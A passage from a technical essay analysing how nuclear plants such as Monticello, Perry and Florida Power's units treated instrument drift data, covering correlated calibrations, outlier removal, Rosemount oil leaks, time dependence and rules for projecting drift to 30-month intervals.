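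The performance argument is mistaken because the factor depends only on how well the sample determines the standard deviation. An excellent instrument with twelve calibrations still needs a factor of 3.162, but that factor multiplies a small standard deviation. Entering the same shift five times adds no independent observations, though Florida Power's concern about small samples was reasonable. The company fairly described its approach as "at least partially based on qualitative reasoning", and a band built that way should not be labeled as having 95 percent confidence.

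FENOC used a simpler method for Perry. It calculated the statistics at each calibration point, took the most conservative values, either from the points nearest the setting of interest or from any point, and chose the factor from the number of actual calibrations. For one model of Rosemount transmitter, after FENOC had left out two extreme calibrations, the standard deviation ranged from 0.381 percent of span at the bottom of the range to 0.478 at the top. FENOC considered this method more conservative than the staff's composite value, and it did not require FENOC to justify a way of averaging. That transmitter group had 6,088 data points. If each calibration supplied nine, there were about 676 calibrations, and basing the factor on that number instead of 6,088 raises it by less than 5 percent. The correction is large only for small groups, and Florida Power was trying to avoid it for such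 groups.

### Switches that moved together

Monticello's switches have one reading per calibration, so the one-fifth rule does not affect them. They have a different problem. Technicians usually calibrate the four switches of a group on the same day, and the two groups often within days or weeks of each other. These are the observed drifts from six rounds of calibration in the tables of Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant, with switches A to D in order:

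| Round | Reactor-pressure switches (psi) | Turbine switches (psi) |
|---|---|---|
| September 1975 | +18, +11, +11, +9 | +1, +21, +18, +21 |
| February–March 1980 | −15, −7, −10, −17 | −11, −10, −10, −14 |
| February–March 1993 | −11, −11, −6, −15 | −0.5, −4, −9, −6 |
| October 1994 | +12, +13, +6, +10 | +16.5, +18, +12, +17.5 |
| May 1996 | −14, −12, 0, −6 | −9, −14.5, −8, −18 |
| February 2000 | −5, −5, 0, −11 | −11, −11, −7, −14 |

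Eight independent switches with no bias would all move the same way about once in 128 rounds, but these did so four times in fewer than 30. The pattern is most striking in the six rounds but runs through the whole record. In an analysis of variance on the plant's figures, the date of calibration accounts for about 55 percent of the variance among the reactor-pressure switches and 59 percent among the turbine switches. Four of the eight differences beyond ±17.6 psi come from 25 September 1975.

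The groups are in different buildings, so a local disturbance is an unlikely cause. A shared test gauge, the same technicians and the season are all possible causes. In the table, both upward rounds fell in September or October, and all the downward rounds fell between February and May. Rounds roughly 18 months apart alternate between spring and autumn, so a seasonal effect could produce the same alternating signs as a gauge error. The seasonal pattern is weaker in the rest of the record, and the printed tables do not identify the gauge or give the temperature on the day.

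The NRC staff had anticipated this and wanted analysts to investigate whether shared test equipment, personnel or conditions had made calibrations within a group correlated. FENOC investigated this only where a single factor seemed to have driven several instruments out of tolerance, and acknowledged that it had not otherwise evaluated the correlation. It argued that the test equipment's effect is negligible and random because plants calibrate it more often than most of the instruments, and that training removes any habit of reading high or low.

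Errors that vary randomly from one outage to the next can still be shared by readings within an outage. A gauge that reads 10 psi high in October adds 10 psi to the reading for every switch a technician checks with it. FENOC treated different dates as independent because the test equipment and the people change between them. That reasoning implies that readings taken on one date, with the same equipment and people, are not independent of each other.

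As an illustration, suppose that each group of four switches supplies one independent observation per calibration date. No switch has more than 27 differences, so the two groups give about 54 observations instead of 210. The published factors are 2.379 for 50 observations and 2.354 for 55, and interpolation gives 2.36:

8.22 × 2.36 = 19.4 psi

The interval grows by 10 percent, from 17.6 to 19.4 psi. Scaling it to 30 months with the method the plant used for its own figure gives about 24.3 psi, which is above the 23.0 psi allowance for the turbine switches and just below the 24.5 psi allowance for the other group.

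This count is somewhat low, because the switches also move individually. For estimating a standard deviation, four switches that share 57 percent of their variance count as about two independent observations. That gives roughly 108 observations and an interval of 18.3 psi. This calculation ignores that the two groups also move together, so the right interval is probably between 18.3 and 19.4 psi.

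Fewer independent observations also weaken the evidence against pooling. With 27 observations in each group, the F test's limit would be about 1.9, so a ratio of 1.40 would pass, partly because so small a sample can detect only large differences.

The strictest answers to both questions, using only the turbine switches and counting 27 observations, give 8.90 × 2.595 = 23.1 psi, or about 29 psi at 30 months. Replacing 23.0 psi with 29 psi in the 2009 setpoint calculation lowers the highest setpoint from 105 to about 100 psig, before the two final deductions. The chosen setpoint of 95 psig would then have had little margin. The pooled figure is therefore not dangerous, but most of its apparent margin depends on how the records are grouped and counted.

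Joint movement also matters for safety because it weakens redundancy, as the NRC had conceded. If a gauge error caused the October 1994 readings, technicians left all eight switches displaced in the same direction. A setpoint margin that covers one switch's displacement also covers that of the other switches, but if the margin is too small, the other switches are no longer an independent safeguard.

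### Old records and samples of records

The number of calibration dates matters more than the number of instruments, so a record that covers a long period is worth more than one that covers many instruments. The NRC staff told analysts not to exclude data simply for being old, and accepted only two reasons for reducing the amount of data. One is statistical dependence, which calls for combining points. The other is having so much data that collecting it would cost too much. In that case, the analyst should first gather all applicable data regardless of age, then use an automated random process to select instruments, keeping each selected instrument's record complete, and document both steps.

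FENOC's design guide called for a random selection of components, in wording taken from EPRI. When the NRC asked how FENOC had done this, FENOC answered that it could find no sampling method that was random and also covered the spread of data and intervals. It said it had therefore used all the data from the last 90 months, or five fuel cycles, and rejected none from that period. But the 90-month cut-off still excluded older data. Florida Power Corporation also typically used five intervals, and Indiana Michigan Power's guideline allows an analyst to use only the most recent data.

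Monticello used its records back to 1971. If it had used only the last 90 months before May 2003, it would have had 52 of the 210 differences, with a standard deviation of 6.85 psi. The interval would have been 16.2 psi instead of 17.6 psi, even with the larger factor for a smaller sample. The shorter record would have omitted seven of the eight differences that lie beyond the plant's band, including all four from September 1975.

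Old readings can still be unsuitable. Notes from Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant attribute two entries from one day in April 1973 to poor calibration technique, and practice may have improved since. The staff judge a reading by whether it applies to the instrument as the plant now uses it. Monticello therefore left out the reactor-pressure switches' readings from before commercial operation, when process and environmental conditions had probably been different, and kept only the last as-left values from that period as a starting point.

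## When an extreme reading may be left out

Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant also left out readings from one turbine switch, PS-5-14D. In August 1989 a technician found that it had drifted 77.5 psi in 22 months, while none of the 210 differences the plant kept exceeds 25 psi. An outlier is a reading so far from the rest that it may not belong to the same population. The standard deviation depends on squared distances from the mean, so one outlier can widen the drift allowance for a whole group of instruments, and removing it can narrow the allowance again.

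### The test for outliers

The usual test counts how many standard deviations separate a reading from the mean:

T = |x − mean| / s

Here x is the suspect reading and s is the standard deviation of the whole sample, including x. If T is above a critical value, the analyst flags the reading. The critical value must rise with sample size because a large sample nearly always contains an extreme reading. According to Spectroscopy's *Outliers, Part II*, a sample of 100 readings has a 99.4 percent chance of containing at least one more than two standard deviations from the mean, even if nothing is wrong. Florida Power Corporation used a critical value of 2.443 for 16 readings and 2.663 for 25. Monticello used 4.00 for any sample above 150. If drift is normally distributed, only about one in 75 samples of 210 readings would produce a score above 4.00 by chance.

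The test is weaker in small samples because an extreme reading also inflates s. The highest possible score in a sample of n readings is (n − 1)/√n, or 3.75 for 16 readings, so no reading in a sample that small could exceed a critical value of 4.00.

Monticello's engineers removed the readings from PS-5-14D before they tested for outliers. The test found none among the remaining readings. The highest score was 3.11, for a rise of 25 psi in January 1972.

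### Accepted reasons for removal

A high score shows only that a reading is unusual. *Standard Practice for Dealing With Outlying Observations*, from the standards body ASTM, recommends using the test either to support a judgment that a physical cause exists or to start a search for one. An earlier edition, ASTM (2008), also let analysts reject a reading based on the test alone if they knew of no physical cause.

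The NRC staff were stricter in their 1997 review of EPRI's guideline, which FENOC reproduces in extracts. The test may direct an analyst's attention to a reading, but the analyst may remove it only for a specific, documented reason. The staff accepted five:

- an error in copying the data
- an error in the calibration
- an error in the calibration equipment
- a failed instrument
- a design deficiency

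An analyst may, for example, remove readings taken on a day when the tester was broken. The original values must stay legible in the record, with the reason for rejecting them beside them. An unrecorded setpoint change is not an accepted reason for removing a reading. The staff considered it a sign that the data are unreliable, which may mean rejecting the whole data set and reporting the matter to the NRC.

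The staff also ruled out repeated passes of the test. Each removal makes s smaller, which raises the scores of the remaining readings. For example, with a critical value of 2.5, a first pass through Monticello's 210 differences would remove one of +25 psi and two of +21 psi. The standard deviation would fall from 8.22 to 7.79 psi. This would raise the score of a +19 psi difference from 2.38 to 2.56, so a second pass would remove it too. Together, the two passes would shrink the 95/95 interval from 17.6 to 16.5 psi, even though no instrument had changed.

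Drift records warrant stricter treatment than laboratory data because a chemist who discards a doubtful reading can often repeat the measurement, but a plant cannot rerun the last 18 months. The drift allowance also exists to cover large movements, so the most suspicious-looking readings matter most in setting it. The staff thought that removing outliers from a large data set usually makes the results look only slightly better, but that removing them from a small one may hide a real trend. They advised reviewers to regard any removal with "considerable suspicion".

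### Florida Power's change of rule

Florida Power originally omitted drift data from any calibration that failed the as-found acceptance criteria. In October 1995, the NRC staff asked the company to justify this. The practice is circular, because an analyst who discards the readings outside the tolerance will find that drift stays more or less within it.

Florida Power changed the rule the next month. It would now remove a reading outside the tolerance only if the reading also failed the T test and had a cause other than drift, and it would document the reason. The company revised three drift studies immediately and began revising the others. It expected the results to be more conservative.

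In April 1994 a technician found a reactor building pressure switch, BS-62-PS, closing at 3.08 psig. The setpoint was 3.34 psig and the tolerance 0.19 psig, so the old rule would have excluded the reading. Its drift was −1.87 percent of span, in a sample of 16 with a mean of −0.28 percent and a standard deviation of 0.65 percent. That gives a score of about 2.44, almost exactly the critical value, and Florida Power counted it as an outlier. The company still kept the reading because it came from the latest calibration, and no later data could show that something other than drift had moved the switch.

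Keeping the reading was the right decision, even though the company's own formula would have given a tolerance band about 20 percent narrower without it. The statistical case for removing it was also weaker than it looked. Florida Power's spreadsheet divided the sum of squares by 16 when it calculated the standard deviation, but the usual formula for a sample divides by 15. With the usual formula, the score is 2.36 and the switch passes.

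In another study, the test flagged three pressure indicator readings, all within tolerance, and Florida Power kept them. Of the 40 differences in that sample, 27 were zero, so even a modest change stood out.

### The failed switch at Monticello

The history of PS-5-14D is harder to judge. The switch stayed in service after the 77.5 psi drift in August 1989. On 2 April 1991, 19 months later, a technician found it closing at 121 psig. The other three turbine switches had been left at 175 psig in 1989, and if this one had been too, its setpoint had fallen by 54 psi. The plant replaced the switch six days later.

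The engineers removed both readings from the drift analysis. Instrument failure is an accepted reason to remove a reading, and the replacement in 1991 documents that failure. But for the 1989 reading, the evidence of failure is mostly the drift itself. The engineers wrote that the switch "had obviously failed" before that calibration, because the drift was so large compared with the others. The 1991 failure makes an earlier one likely, but nobody had diagnosed a failure in 1989.

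Restoring the 1989 reading alone raises the standard deviation from 8.22 to about 9.8 psi. The reading's test statistic is then about 7.9, above the critical value of 4.00. Scaled to 30 months by the plant's method, the tolerance interval rises from 22.2 psi to about 26 psi, and the higher value exceeds the existing allowance for either group of switches. The plant's conclusion that it did not need to revise its setpoint calculations therefore depended on leaving out this one reading.

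Monticello disclosed and explained the removal, but its tables leave the rejected entries blank. The notes give the size of the 1989 drift and the 1991 as-found value but not the 1989 as-left value, so a reader cannot fully reconstruct the second drift. The conclusions state that the test identified no outliers, which is accurate only for the readings that remained after the removal.

The engineers also argued that an improved drift-monitoring programme, due to start at the end of the project, would have caught the failure earlier. That is a reason to expect fewer such failures in future, but under the old programme a badly displaced switch still went back into service for 19 months.

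### Two transmitters at Perry

At Perry, the removal affected a much larger data set, FENOC's 6,088 data points for Rosemount's 1153DB transmitter. Two nine-point calibrations, on two different transmitters, supplied less than 0.3 percent of the points but accounted for 40 percent of the tolerance interval. These are the standard deviations with and without them, in percent of span:

| Point in the range | With both calibrations | Without them |
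|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.615 | 0.381 |
| 100% | 1.110 | 0.478 |

Removal lowered the standard deviation at the top of the range by 57 percent here, although the staff expected it to make little difference in a large data set.

If the data came from about 676 calibrations and the two extreme transmitters shifted equally, each must have moved by about 18 percent of span at the top of the range, or 38 times the standard deviation of the rest. With both included, the standard deviation no longer described the typical transmitter, since 94 percent of the points lay within one standard deviation of the mean, compared with 68 percent in a normal distribution.

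FENOC told the NRC that this was the only removal it had made without the kind of specific justification the staff required, and that the removal made the drift figure less conservative. The plant had later declared both transmitters failed and replaced them. FENOC said the readings would never have entered the data set if the plant had done so as soon as it found the extreme drift.

FENOC argued mainly that an inflated drift figure would let more faulty transmitters pass in later monitoring. With a tolerance factor of about 2.05, the limit at the top of the range would be 2.3 percent of span if the two calibrations were included and 1.0 percent if they were left out. A transmitter that drifted 2 percent would be more than four standard deviations from normal behaviour but would still pass under the wider limit. FENOC judged that detecting such transmitters did more for safety than the extra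 margin.

The objection to excluding failed instruments is that the plant was relying on them. Nobody knew they had failed until a technician tested them, and an accident before then could have required them to work. The setpoint margin is supposed to cover the errors of instruments in service, including those about to be declared broken. An analyst who removes every instrument that turned out to be faulty is left with only the drift of instruments that were working properly.

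This objection is correct about the exposure, but keeping the readings would have done little to reduce it. Neither a 1.0 percent margin nor a 2.3 percent margin covers a shift of 18 percent, and at Monticello an allowance of 26 psi would not have covered a drift of 77.5 psi. Plants have to protect against errors of that size by using redundant channels, comparing those channels while the reactor runs, and testing often enough to find failures. So it was reasonable for FENOC to leave the readings out of the drift allowance, provided that the plant counted the two events as failures elsewhere. Two failures in about 676 calibrations is a rate of 0.3 percent, and a longer interval between calibrations gives each failure more time to go unnoticed.

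The NRC staff asked plants to check each group of instruments for past failures that simple drift statistics might miss. FENOC reviewed failures separately and concluded that almost all the instruments had performed reliably. The argument for keeping a reading is much stronger when it is only moderately extreme and has no known cause, as with BS-62-PS. In that case, a somewhat wider band would cover the same movement if it happened again.

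### Oil leaks in Rosemount transmitters

All of this assumes that engineers can tell a drifting instrument from a failed one. A defect in Rosemount transmitters showed how hard that can be. Oil in the sealed sensing module carries the pressure to the sensing element. In 1987 several transmitters failed at Millstone Unit 3 in Connecticut, and Rosemount traced the failures to oil leaking very slowly past a seal between glass and metal.

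NRC's *Bulletin 90-01* (1990) lists the symptoms of a leak. The first to appear in normal operation is "a sustained drift". Later the transmitter may respond slowly, or fail to follow a change in pressure at all. Some transmitters gave no clear sign during operation, and only destructive examination of the module could confirm a leak. Rosemount had confirmed about 90 such failures by then. NRC's *Bulletin 90-01, Supplement 1* (1992) reports about 50 more by December 1992. The NRC was particularly concerned because the same defect could disable several redundant channels without anyone noticing.

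An outlier test is poorly suited to detecting such a leak because it is applied to one reading at a time. Suppose a transmitter loses 0.5 percent of span in each calibration interval, in a group with a standard deviation of 0.478 percent. The technician corrects the shift at each calibration, so every difference scores about 1, and nothing is flagged until the transmitter is close to failure. The leak shows up instead as a run of differences in the same direction from the same instrument.

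The NRC therefore asked plants to review their records, for example the last three calibrations of each transmitter, and to track changes in its zero and span. In contrast, the staff's 1997 advice on drift studies was to test the group for trends rather than the individual instruments. A group average helps estimate typical drift, but it can easily hide one leaking transmitter among dozens of sound ones.

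Once a plant has diagnosed a leak, it has an accepted reason to remove readings, but it still has to decide how many, because nobody can say exactly when the leak began. Removing only the last reading leaves the leak's earlier effects in the drift figure, while removing the transmitter's whole history probably discards some ordinary drift as well. Monticello's engineers faced the same difficulty when they decided that their switch had already failed by August 1989.

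Removing an extreme reading also makes sense only if the defect behind it is gone from the plant. Rosemount changed its manufacturing process, and by the end of 1992 only one transmitter made after 11 July 1989 was known to have failed from oil loss. Among older transmitters, failures became less common after long service under pressure. Rosemount set the threshold for this at 60,000 or 130,000 psi-months, depending on the transmitter's range. At 1,000 psi, a transmitter reaches the lower threshold after five years.

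Centerior Energy's *Update on Potential Loss of Fill-Oil in Rosemount Transmitters* (1990) shows that Perry's operator had been reporting to the NRC on its suspect transmitters since at least 1990. In 2000 FENOC attributed many of the plant's readings beyond the allowable value to oil loss. It said that almost all the transmitters at risk had been replaced or had passed the threshold. One, which helped to detect high flow in a main steam line, was still 49 months from reaching it. FENOC considered this acceptable because the transmitter was one of several channels, operators would probably notice a leak by comparing them, and a single suspect transmitter could not cause a common failure.

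The calibration interval limits how soon a technician can find a leak. The NRC began allowing 24-month intervals in 1991, and in 1992 it warned that the normal interval might be too long to detect this kind of deterioration with high confidence.

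## Whether drift grows with time and how it is projected to a longer interval

None of Monticello's 210 drift figures covers an interval longer than 24.9 months, but the plant needed a figure for 30 months. Its engineers therefore tested whether drift grew with the length of the interval, then chose a rule for projecting the 17.6 psi they had calculated from the whole record to 30 months. The tests gave conflicting results, and the usual rules give projections from 17.6 to about 22 psi.

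### Growth in the mean and growth in the scatter

Drift can grow in two ways. The instruments may all drift in the same direction, so the average moves steadily away from zero. Or some may rise while others fall, so the average stays near zero but the spread widens. Suppose four switches drift by +2, +1, −1 and −2 psi over six months, and by +8, +4, −4 and −8 psi over 24 months. The average is zero both times, but the spread has quadrupled, and the setpoint margin has to cover a switch that moves 8 psi.

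The NRC staff, in the review that FENOC excerpts, wanted "time-dependent drift" to mean growth in the scatter, measured by the standard deviation. Castrup (2005), in *Calibration Intervals from Variables Data*, presents a general method for setting calibration intervals that instead assumes the mean drift follows a curve starting at zero and the scatter around the curve stays constant. That suits an instrument that ages steadily in one direction, but it would miss the growth in the four-switch example.

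### Plots and bins

The simplest check is to plot each drift value against its calibration interval and look for a trend or a spread that grows with the interval. The plot is easy to misread, because intervals with more readings tend to include more extreme values and so look more scattered even when the underlying spread is the same.

Binning avoids this by sorting the figures by interval and calculating a standard deviation for each group. These are the bins that Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant used:

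| Intervals in the bin (months) | Average interval | Differences | Mean (psi) | Standard deviation (psi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–1.1 | 0.9 | 23 | +2.2 | 5.5 |
| 1.9–3.4 | 2.1 | 9 | −0.4 | 4.8 |
| 4.4–6.5 | 5.1 | 9 | +2.1 | 4.5 |
| 8.2–13.9 | 11.1 | 49 | +2.6 | 9.0 |
| 15.0–22.4 | 19.0 | 96 | −2.9 | 8.5 |
| 22.9–24.9 | 23.9 | 24 | −1.8 | 6.7 |

The engineers set aside the two bins with nine differences each and applied an F test to the most and least scattered of the other four. The variance at around 11 months was 2.72 times the variance at around one month, above the test's limit of 1.91, so the test indicated that drift grew with time.

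That limit is meant for two groups chosen in advance. Picking the two most extreme of four groups makes a false alarm more likely than the nominal 5 percent. The scatter also stops growing after about 11 months and then falls. If the engineers had compared the shortest bin with the longest, the ratio would have been 1.49, well below a limit of about 2.0.

Interval length is also confounded with calibration date. Of the 49 differences in the most scattered bin, 48 date from 1972 to 1982, when the plant was newer and calibrated its instruments more often. Some of the apparent effect of a longer interval may therefore be an effect of the period. Florida Power Corporation checked for this by plotting drift against calibration date as well as against interval length.

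The NRC staff had a more basic doubt about bins, because an analyst can choose their number and size freely. The staff considered the procedure invalid if the analyst chooses them after seeing the data. FENOC replied that it had sorted its records by how often the plant calibrated each instrument, such as monthly, quarterly or at each refuelling, and that it used the bins only to check whether drift grew over time, not to calculate it.

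This answers most of the objection, because a maintenance schedule gives an analyst little room to influence the result. FENOC still decided which frequencies had enough samples to compare after collecting the data. Monticello took its bin edges from a written plant procedure, which is a better safeguard. The position of its last edge also has little effect on the measured spread. Moving that edge from 22.5 months to 21 more than doubles the number of differences in the longest bin, from 24 to 51, but raises their standard deviation only from 6.7 to 6.9 psi.

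### Regression and the charge of circularity

Regression fits a straight line to all the points, with drift on one axis and interval on the other. A slope that differs clearly from zero means the average drift changes with time. In the four-switch example, the line would be flat because the rises and falls cancel at both intervals.

The NRC staff's sharpest criticism of the EPRI guideline was that most of its methods examined drift rather than the scatter of drift. The staff concluded that regression cannot detect growth in scatter. Using a regression of drift to rule out such growth is "circular reasoning" because the analyst treats a plainly uninformative result as evidence that scatter is not growing. The staff added that the regression's slope and intercept might be artifacts of the sample size.

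FENOC answered that it had not relied on that regression alone. It had also compared standard deviations between bins, which it called the most recommended method, and run a regression on the absolute value of drift. Where it had too few records for a detailed evaluation, it assumed that drift grew with time. Overall, it assumed some growth for most of its instruments.

Taking absolute values removes the signs, so rises and falls no longer cancel. For normally distributed drift centred on zero, the average absolute value is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so a widening scatter tilts the line upwards. The line also rises if the mean moves away from zero, so a positive slope alone cannot distinguish a shifting mean from a widening scatter. Measurement error can still hide real growth.

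Any regression also needs a good spread of calibration intervals. Florida Power Corporation pointed out that a plant's intervals tend to cluster around a few lengths, and that the regression line then pivots around the largest cluster. Its reactor building pressure switches had 16 differences, all from intervals of roughly 12 or 18 months. The regression of absolute drift sloped downwards, which would mean that the switches drifted less the longer they went between calibrations. The company did not trust the slope and projected some growth in drift.

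The company was less cautious with three transmitter channels that sense low pressure in the reactor coolant system. It had 72 differences for these channels, from intervals of 8.5 to 17.9 months. The regression of absolute drift was almost flat, and if drift did not depend on time, a slope at least that steep would occur by chance 84 percent of the time. The company concluded that drift was independent of time and applied the existing limits unchanged to a 30-month interval.

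Florida Power's own printout gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the slope of −0.016 to +0.013 percent of span per month. At the upper end, an extra 15 months would add about 0.2 percent of span to an average drift of 0.17 percent, so the records could not rule out drift more than doubling by 30 months. Even that interval is too narrow, because it counts the five points of each calibration as independent. The error did not affect the setpoints, because the company based them on the transmitter manufacturer's 30-month drift figure.

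The drift studies also cite EPRI's general finding that drift "rarely showed any significant indication of time dependency". If most of the records behind that finding came from clustered intervals, the tests had little chance of detecting time dependency, and the finding is weak evidence that the instruments' drift doesn't grow with time.

### Monticello's conflicting results

Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant ran both regressions on all 210 differences and judged each by three criteria:

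| | Drift | Absolute drift | Indicates growth if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope (psi per month) | −0.230 | +0.111 | |
| R-squared | 0.044 | 0.028 | above 0.09 |
| P value | 0.002 | 0.015 | below 0.05 |
| F value | 9.54 | 5.99 | above 3.04 |

R-squared is the share of the variance that the line accounts for. The P value is the probability of a slope at least this steep if there were no trend. Both regressions indicated growth by the last two criteria but not by the first.

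The results conflict less than they appear to. With 210 points, a regression can detect a slight trend even when nearly all the variation has other causes. An R-squared of 0.03 means that the interval is a poor predictor of how far any one switch will drift, but the typical drift may still change with the interval.

The P and F criteria also provide the same evidence. In a regression on a single variable, F is the square of the t statistic that gives the P value, so the two tests must agree if the analyst sets them up consistently. The engineers looked up their F limit with two degrees of freedom in the numerator, but the regression has one. The correct limit is 3.89, and both F values still exceed it.

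The P values are too low because switches calibrated on the same day tended to drift together. Treating each round of calibrations as a cluster raises both P values to between about 0.02 and 0.06, depending on whether the two groups of switches count as separate. With this correction, the evidence that drift grows with time is borderline.

The engineers treated the mean and the scatter differently. They dismissed growth in the mean because the fitted line crosses zero near the middle of the range of intervals. This is partly reasonable, because steady drift would start at zero and move away from it, whereas the fitted line starts at +2.7 psi at an interval of zero, which drift cannot explain. But this does not rule out steady drift. A line forced to start at zero, as in Castrup's model, falls by 0.08 psi a month and reaches −2.4 psi at 30 months.

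For the scatter, the engineers found the bins hard to interpret alone but gave weight to the F test between bins and the regression of absolute drift. An earlier draft had called the drift "moderately" time-dependent. A reviewer objected that most of the tests indicated growth and asked for a stronger justification for "moderately". The engineers changed the classification to "strongly" time-dependent, which they described as conservative, without having established how drift grows.

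### Three rules for projection

Each rule for extending a drift figure follows from a different picture of what the instrument does between calibrations.

The first possibility is that the scatter stays constant over time. This can happen when the instrument wanders around a stable value or when most of the apparent drift is measurement error. The drift figure for the observed interval then also applies to 30 months.

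The second rule assumes that drift accumulates in independent steps. Divide the interval into *n* equal periods, and suppose that the change in each has variance *v* and does not depend on the changes before it. Variances of independent changes add, so:

variance after *n* periods = *n* × *v*

standard deviation after *n* periods = √*n* × √*v*

Extending the interval from the observed *T* months to 30 months multiplies the number of periods by 30/*T*, and therefore the standard deviation by √(30/*T*).

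Under the third rule, each instrument drifts at its own constant rate. If instrument *i* drifts *r* psi every month, its drift after *t* months is *r* × *t*. Some rates are positive and others negative, and their standard deviation across the group is σ. The standard deviation of drift after *t* months is then σ × *t*, so extending the interval from *T* to 30 months multiplies it by 30/*T*.

FENOC used all three at Perry, following General Electric's setpoint method. It left the calculated drift unchanged where it could show that drift was not correlated with time, applied the square root where it could not prove that drift was independent of time, and scaled drift in direct proportion to time where there were strong signs of growth.

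Monticello's engineers started from 17.6 psi and assigned it to 23.9 months, the average interval in their longest bin. The three rules give:

- constant scatter: 17.6 psi
- square-root growth: 17.6 × √(30/23.9) = 19.7 psi
- linear growth: 17.6 × (30/23.9) = 22.1 psi

They classified the drift as strongly time-dependent, so they used the third rule. The plant reports 22.2 psi, perhaps because its spreadsheet used a less rounded interval. The reviewer's comment probably changed the result by about 2.5 psi, if classifying the drift as "moderately" time-dependent would have meant using the square-root rule, as it did at Perry.

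These switches do not behave as the linear rule assumes. A switch with a steady rate would drift in the same direction in every interval, but PS-2-3-51A usually reversed direction from one interval to the next. The rule also scales up measurement error. If 44 percent of the variance is measurement error, as the short intervals suggest, and only the rest grows linearly, the projection falls to about 20.3 psi.

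The starting point errs the other way. The 17.6 psi comes from all 210 differences, whose average interval is 14.4 months, yet the engineers scaled it as though it described drift at 23.9. If drift really grows strongly with time, a figure that includes the short intervals understates drift at the long ones. The effect of the starting point is larger than that of the rule:

| Starting figure | Constant (psi) | Square root (psi) | Linear (psi) |
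|---|---|---|---|
| All differences, assigned to 23.9 months | 17.6 | 19.7 | 22.1 |
| All differences, assigned to 14.4 months | 17.6 | 25.4 | 36.7 |
| The 96 differences around 19.0 months | 19.1 | 24.1 | 30.2 |
| The 24 differences around 23.9 months | 17.7 | 19.8 | 22.2 |

The last row supports the plant's choice. The longest bin has a standard deviation of 6.67 psi, and multiplying it by the tolerance factor for 24 observations, about 2.65, gives a band of 17.7 psi. The engineers' figure matches what the switches did over intervals of that length, though the reason it does is not in their calculation. The evidence is still thin, because the 24 differences come from only six rounds of calibration. If they count as about twelve independent observations, the factor rises to 3.162 and the band to 21.1 psi, before any projection.

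The second row overestimates drift for these switches. Linear growth from 14.4 months implies a band of about 29 psi at 23.9 months, but no difference in the longest bin exceeds 14.5 psi. The third row is harder to dismiss because it is based on four times as many differences as the last row.

The regression of absolute drift is a rough cross-check. Its line reaches 8.3 psi at 30 months, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 10.4 psi and, with the plant's factor of 2.143, a band of 22.2 psi. The exact agreement is a coincidence, and the NRC staff did not accept regression as a way to extrapolate. The cross-check still suggests that 22 psi is reasonable, although the linear rule describes these switches' drift poorly.

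### Florida Power's formula

Florida Power Corporation intended to use the square-root rule. Its letter to the NRC states that the drift in each period is random and independent, and that the company would therefore combine the periods as the square root of the sum of their squares. With AI as the average interval in months, its drift studies apply this formula:

30-month drift = tolerance × √[(AI/AI)² + ((30 − AI)/AI)²]

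The first term represents one average interval, and the second represents the remaining time. If drift in the two periods is independent and its variance grows in proportion to time, the second term should be (30 − AI)/AI without the square. The sum would then be 30/AI, which gives the square-root rule. By squaring the ratio, the company assumed that drift grows linearly within the remaining time but is independent of the drift before it, and no single model of the instrument leads to both assumptions.

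The two versions agree only when the average interval is 15 months or 30. For shorter averages the company's formula gives more drift, and for averages between 15 and 30 months it gives less:

| Average interval (months) | Florida Power's multiplier | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | 2.05 | 1.67 |
| 15 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 18 | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 1.22 |
| 23.9 | 1.03 | 1.12 |

The company's results follow the printed formula. For a pressure recorder with an average calibration interval of 10.74 months, it projected that the upper limit would widen from 1.32 percent of span to 2.7 percent, while the square-root rule gives 2.2 percent. For the reactor building pressure switches, with an average interval of 16.52 months, it projected that the lower limit would widen from −2.2 percent to −2.9 percent, while the square-root rule gives −3.0 percent.

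The formula is thus conservative for records with many short intervals, but its result is about 7 percent too low for a plant that has calibrated every 18 months, the usual case when an owner asks for a 24-month interval. For Monticello's figures it would have given 18.2 psi, which is closer to the value for no growth than to the 19.7 psi given by the rule it was meant to apply.

### Drift bias

The rules above apply to the random part of drift. Engineers treat a mean drift that differs clearly from zero as a bias. Random errors partly cancel, but a bias acts in the same direction every time, so engineers add it in full after taking the square root of the sum of the squared random errors.

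FENOC illustrated this for the NRC with random errors of 0.5 percent for accuracy, 0.9 percent for setting tolerance and 1.150 percent for drift, and a mean drift of 0.337 percent. If the mean counts as a bias, the total error is:

√(0.5² + 0.9² + 1.150²) + 0.337 = 1.54 + 0.34 = 1.88 percent

If the mean is small enough to be attributed to chance, it drops out and the total is 1.54 percent. Putting the mean under the square root with the other terms would give 1.58 percent, so nearly all of its effect would disappear.

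The classification therefore matters, and the NRC had questioned FENOC's threshold for treating a mean drift as a bias. In this example, FENOC's table set the threshold at 0.258 percent, but its formula gave 0.337 percent. The NRC staff thought the lower number was not cautious enough. FENOC replied, correctly, that a lower threshold is more cautious because the plant then treats more mean drifts as biases and adds them in full.

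Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant included no bias because its mean drift, 0.05 percent of span, was below a threshold of 0.1 percent. But that mean combines short and long intervals, whose drifts partly cancel. The 90 differences from intervals under 15 months have a mean of about +2.2 psi, and the 120 from longer intervals have a mean of −2.6 psi. The longer intervals resemble the proposed one, and their mean drift is 0.23 percent of span in magnitude, more than twice the threshold.

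If this is real creep at a steady rate, it should grow from −2.6 psi at an average of 20 months to about −4 psi at 30 months. The line that starts from zero gives −2.4 psi. Adding the full −4 psi would lower the bottom of the 30-month band from −22 to about −26 psi. Downward drift is in the safe direction for the turbine switches, so leaving the bias out did not weaken the setpoint. The creep may be partly seasonal, like the switches' shared movements.

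### Beyond the longest recorded interval

All these calculations assume that drift after the last observation continues as it did before. The NRC staff preferred that plants not rely on this assumption. They wanted records that cover at least the proposed interval and preferably several times as much. They said a plant could get such records by borrowing data on nearly identical instruments from other plants or industries, or by joining successive intervals between which nobody had adjusted the instrument. If neither was possible, the staff would accept a projection from a model, provided that the plant justified the model and projected no further than 30 months. They also allowed for the conclusion that a plant had too little data.

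FENOC used no outside data, although it joined intervals in some cases. For most instruments it compared calibrations at around 18 months with others at one, three or six months. It argued that no new cause of drift appeared to arise between 18 and 24 months. This is plausible for temperature changes or vibration, which act from the first day, but less convincing for slow deterioration such as the Rosemount oil leaks.

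A formal margin of error does not remove the problem. Castrup gives one for predicting a single future drift. For a straight line that starts from zero, with *s* the scatter around the line and *tᵢ* the recorded intervals, it is:

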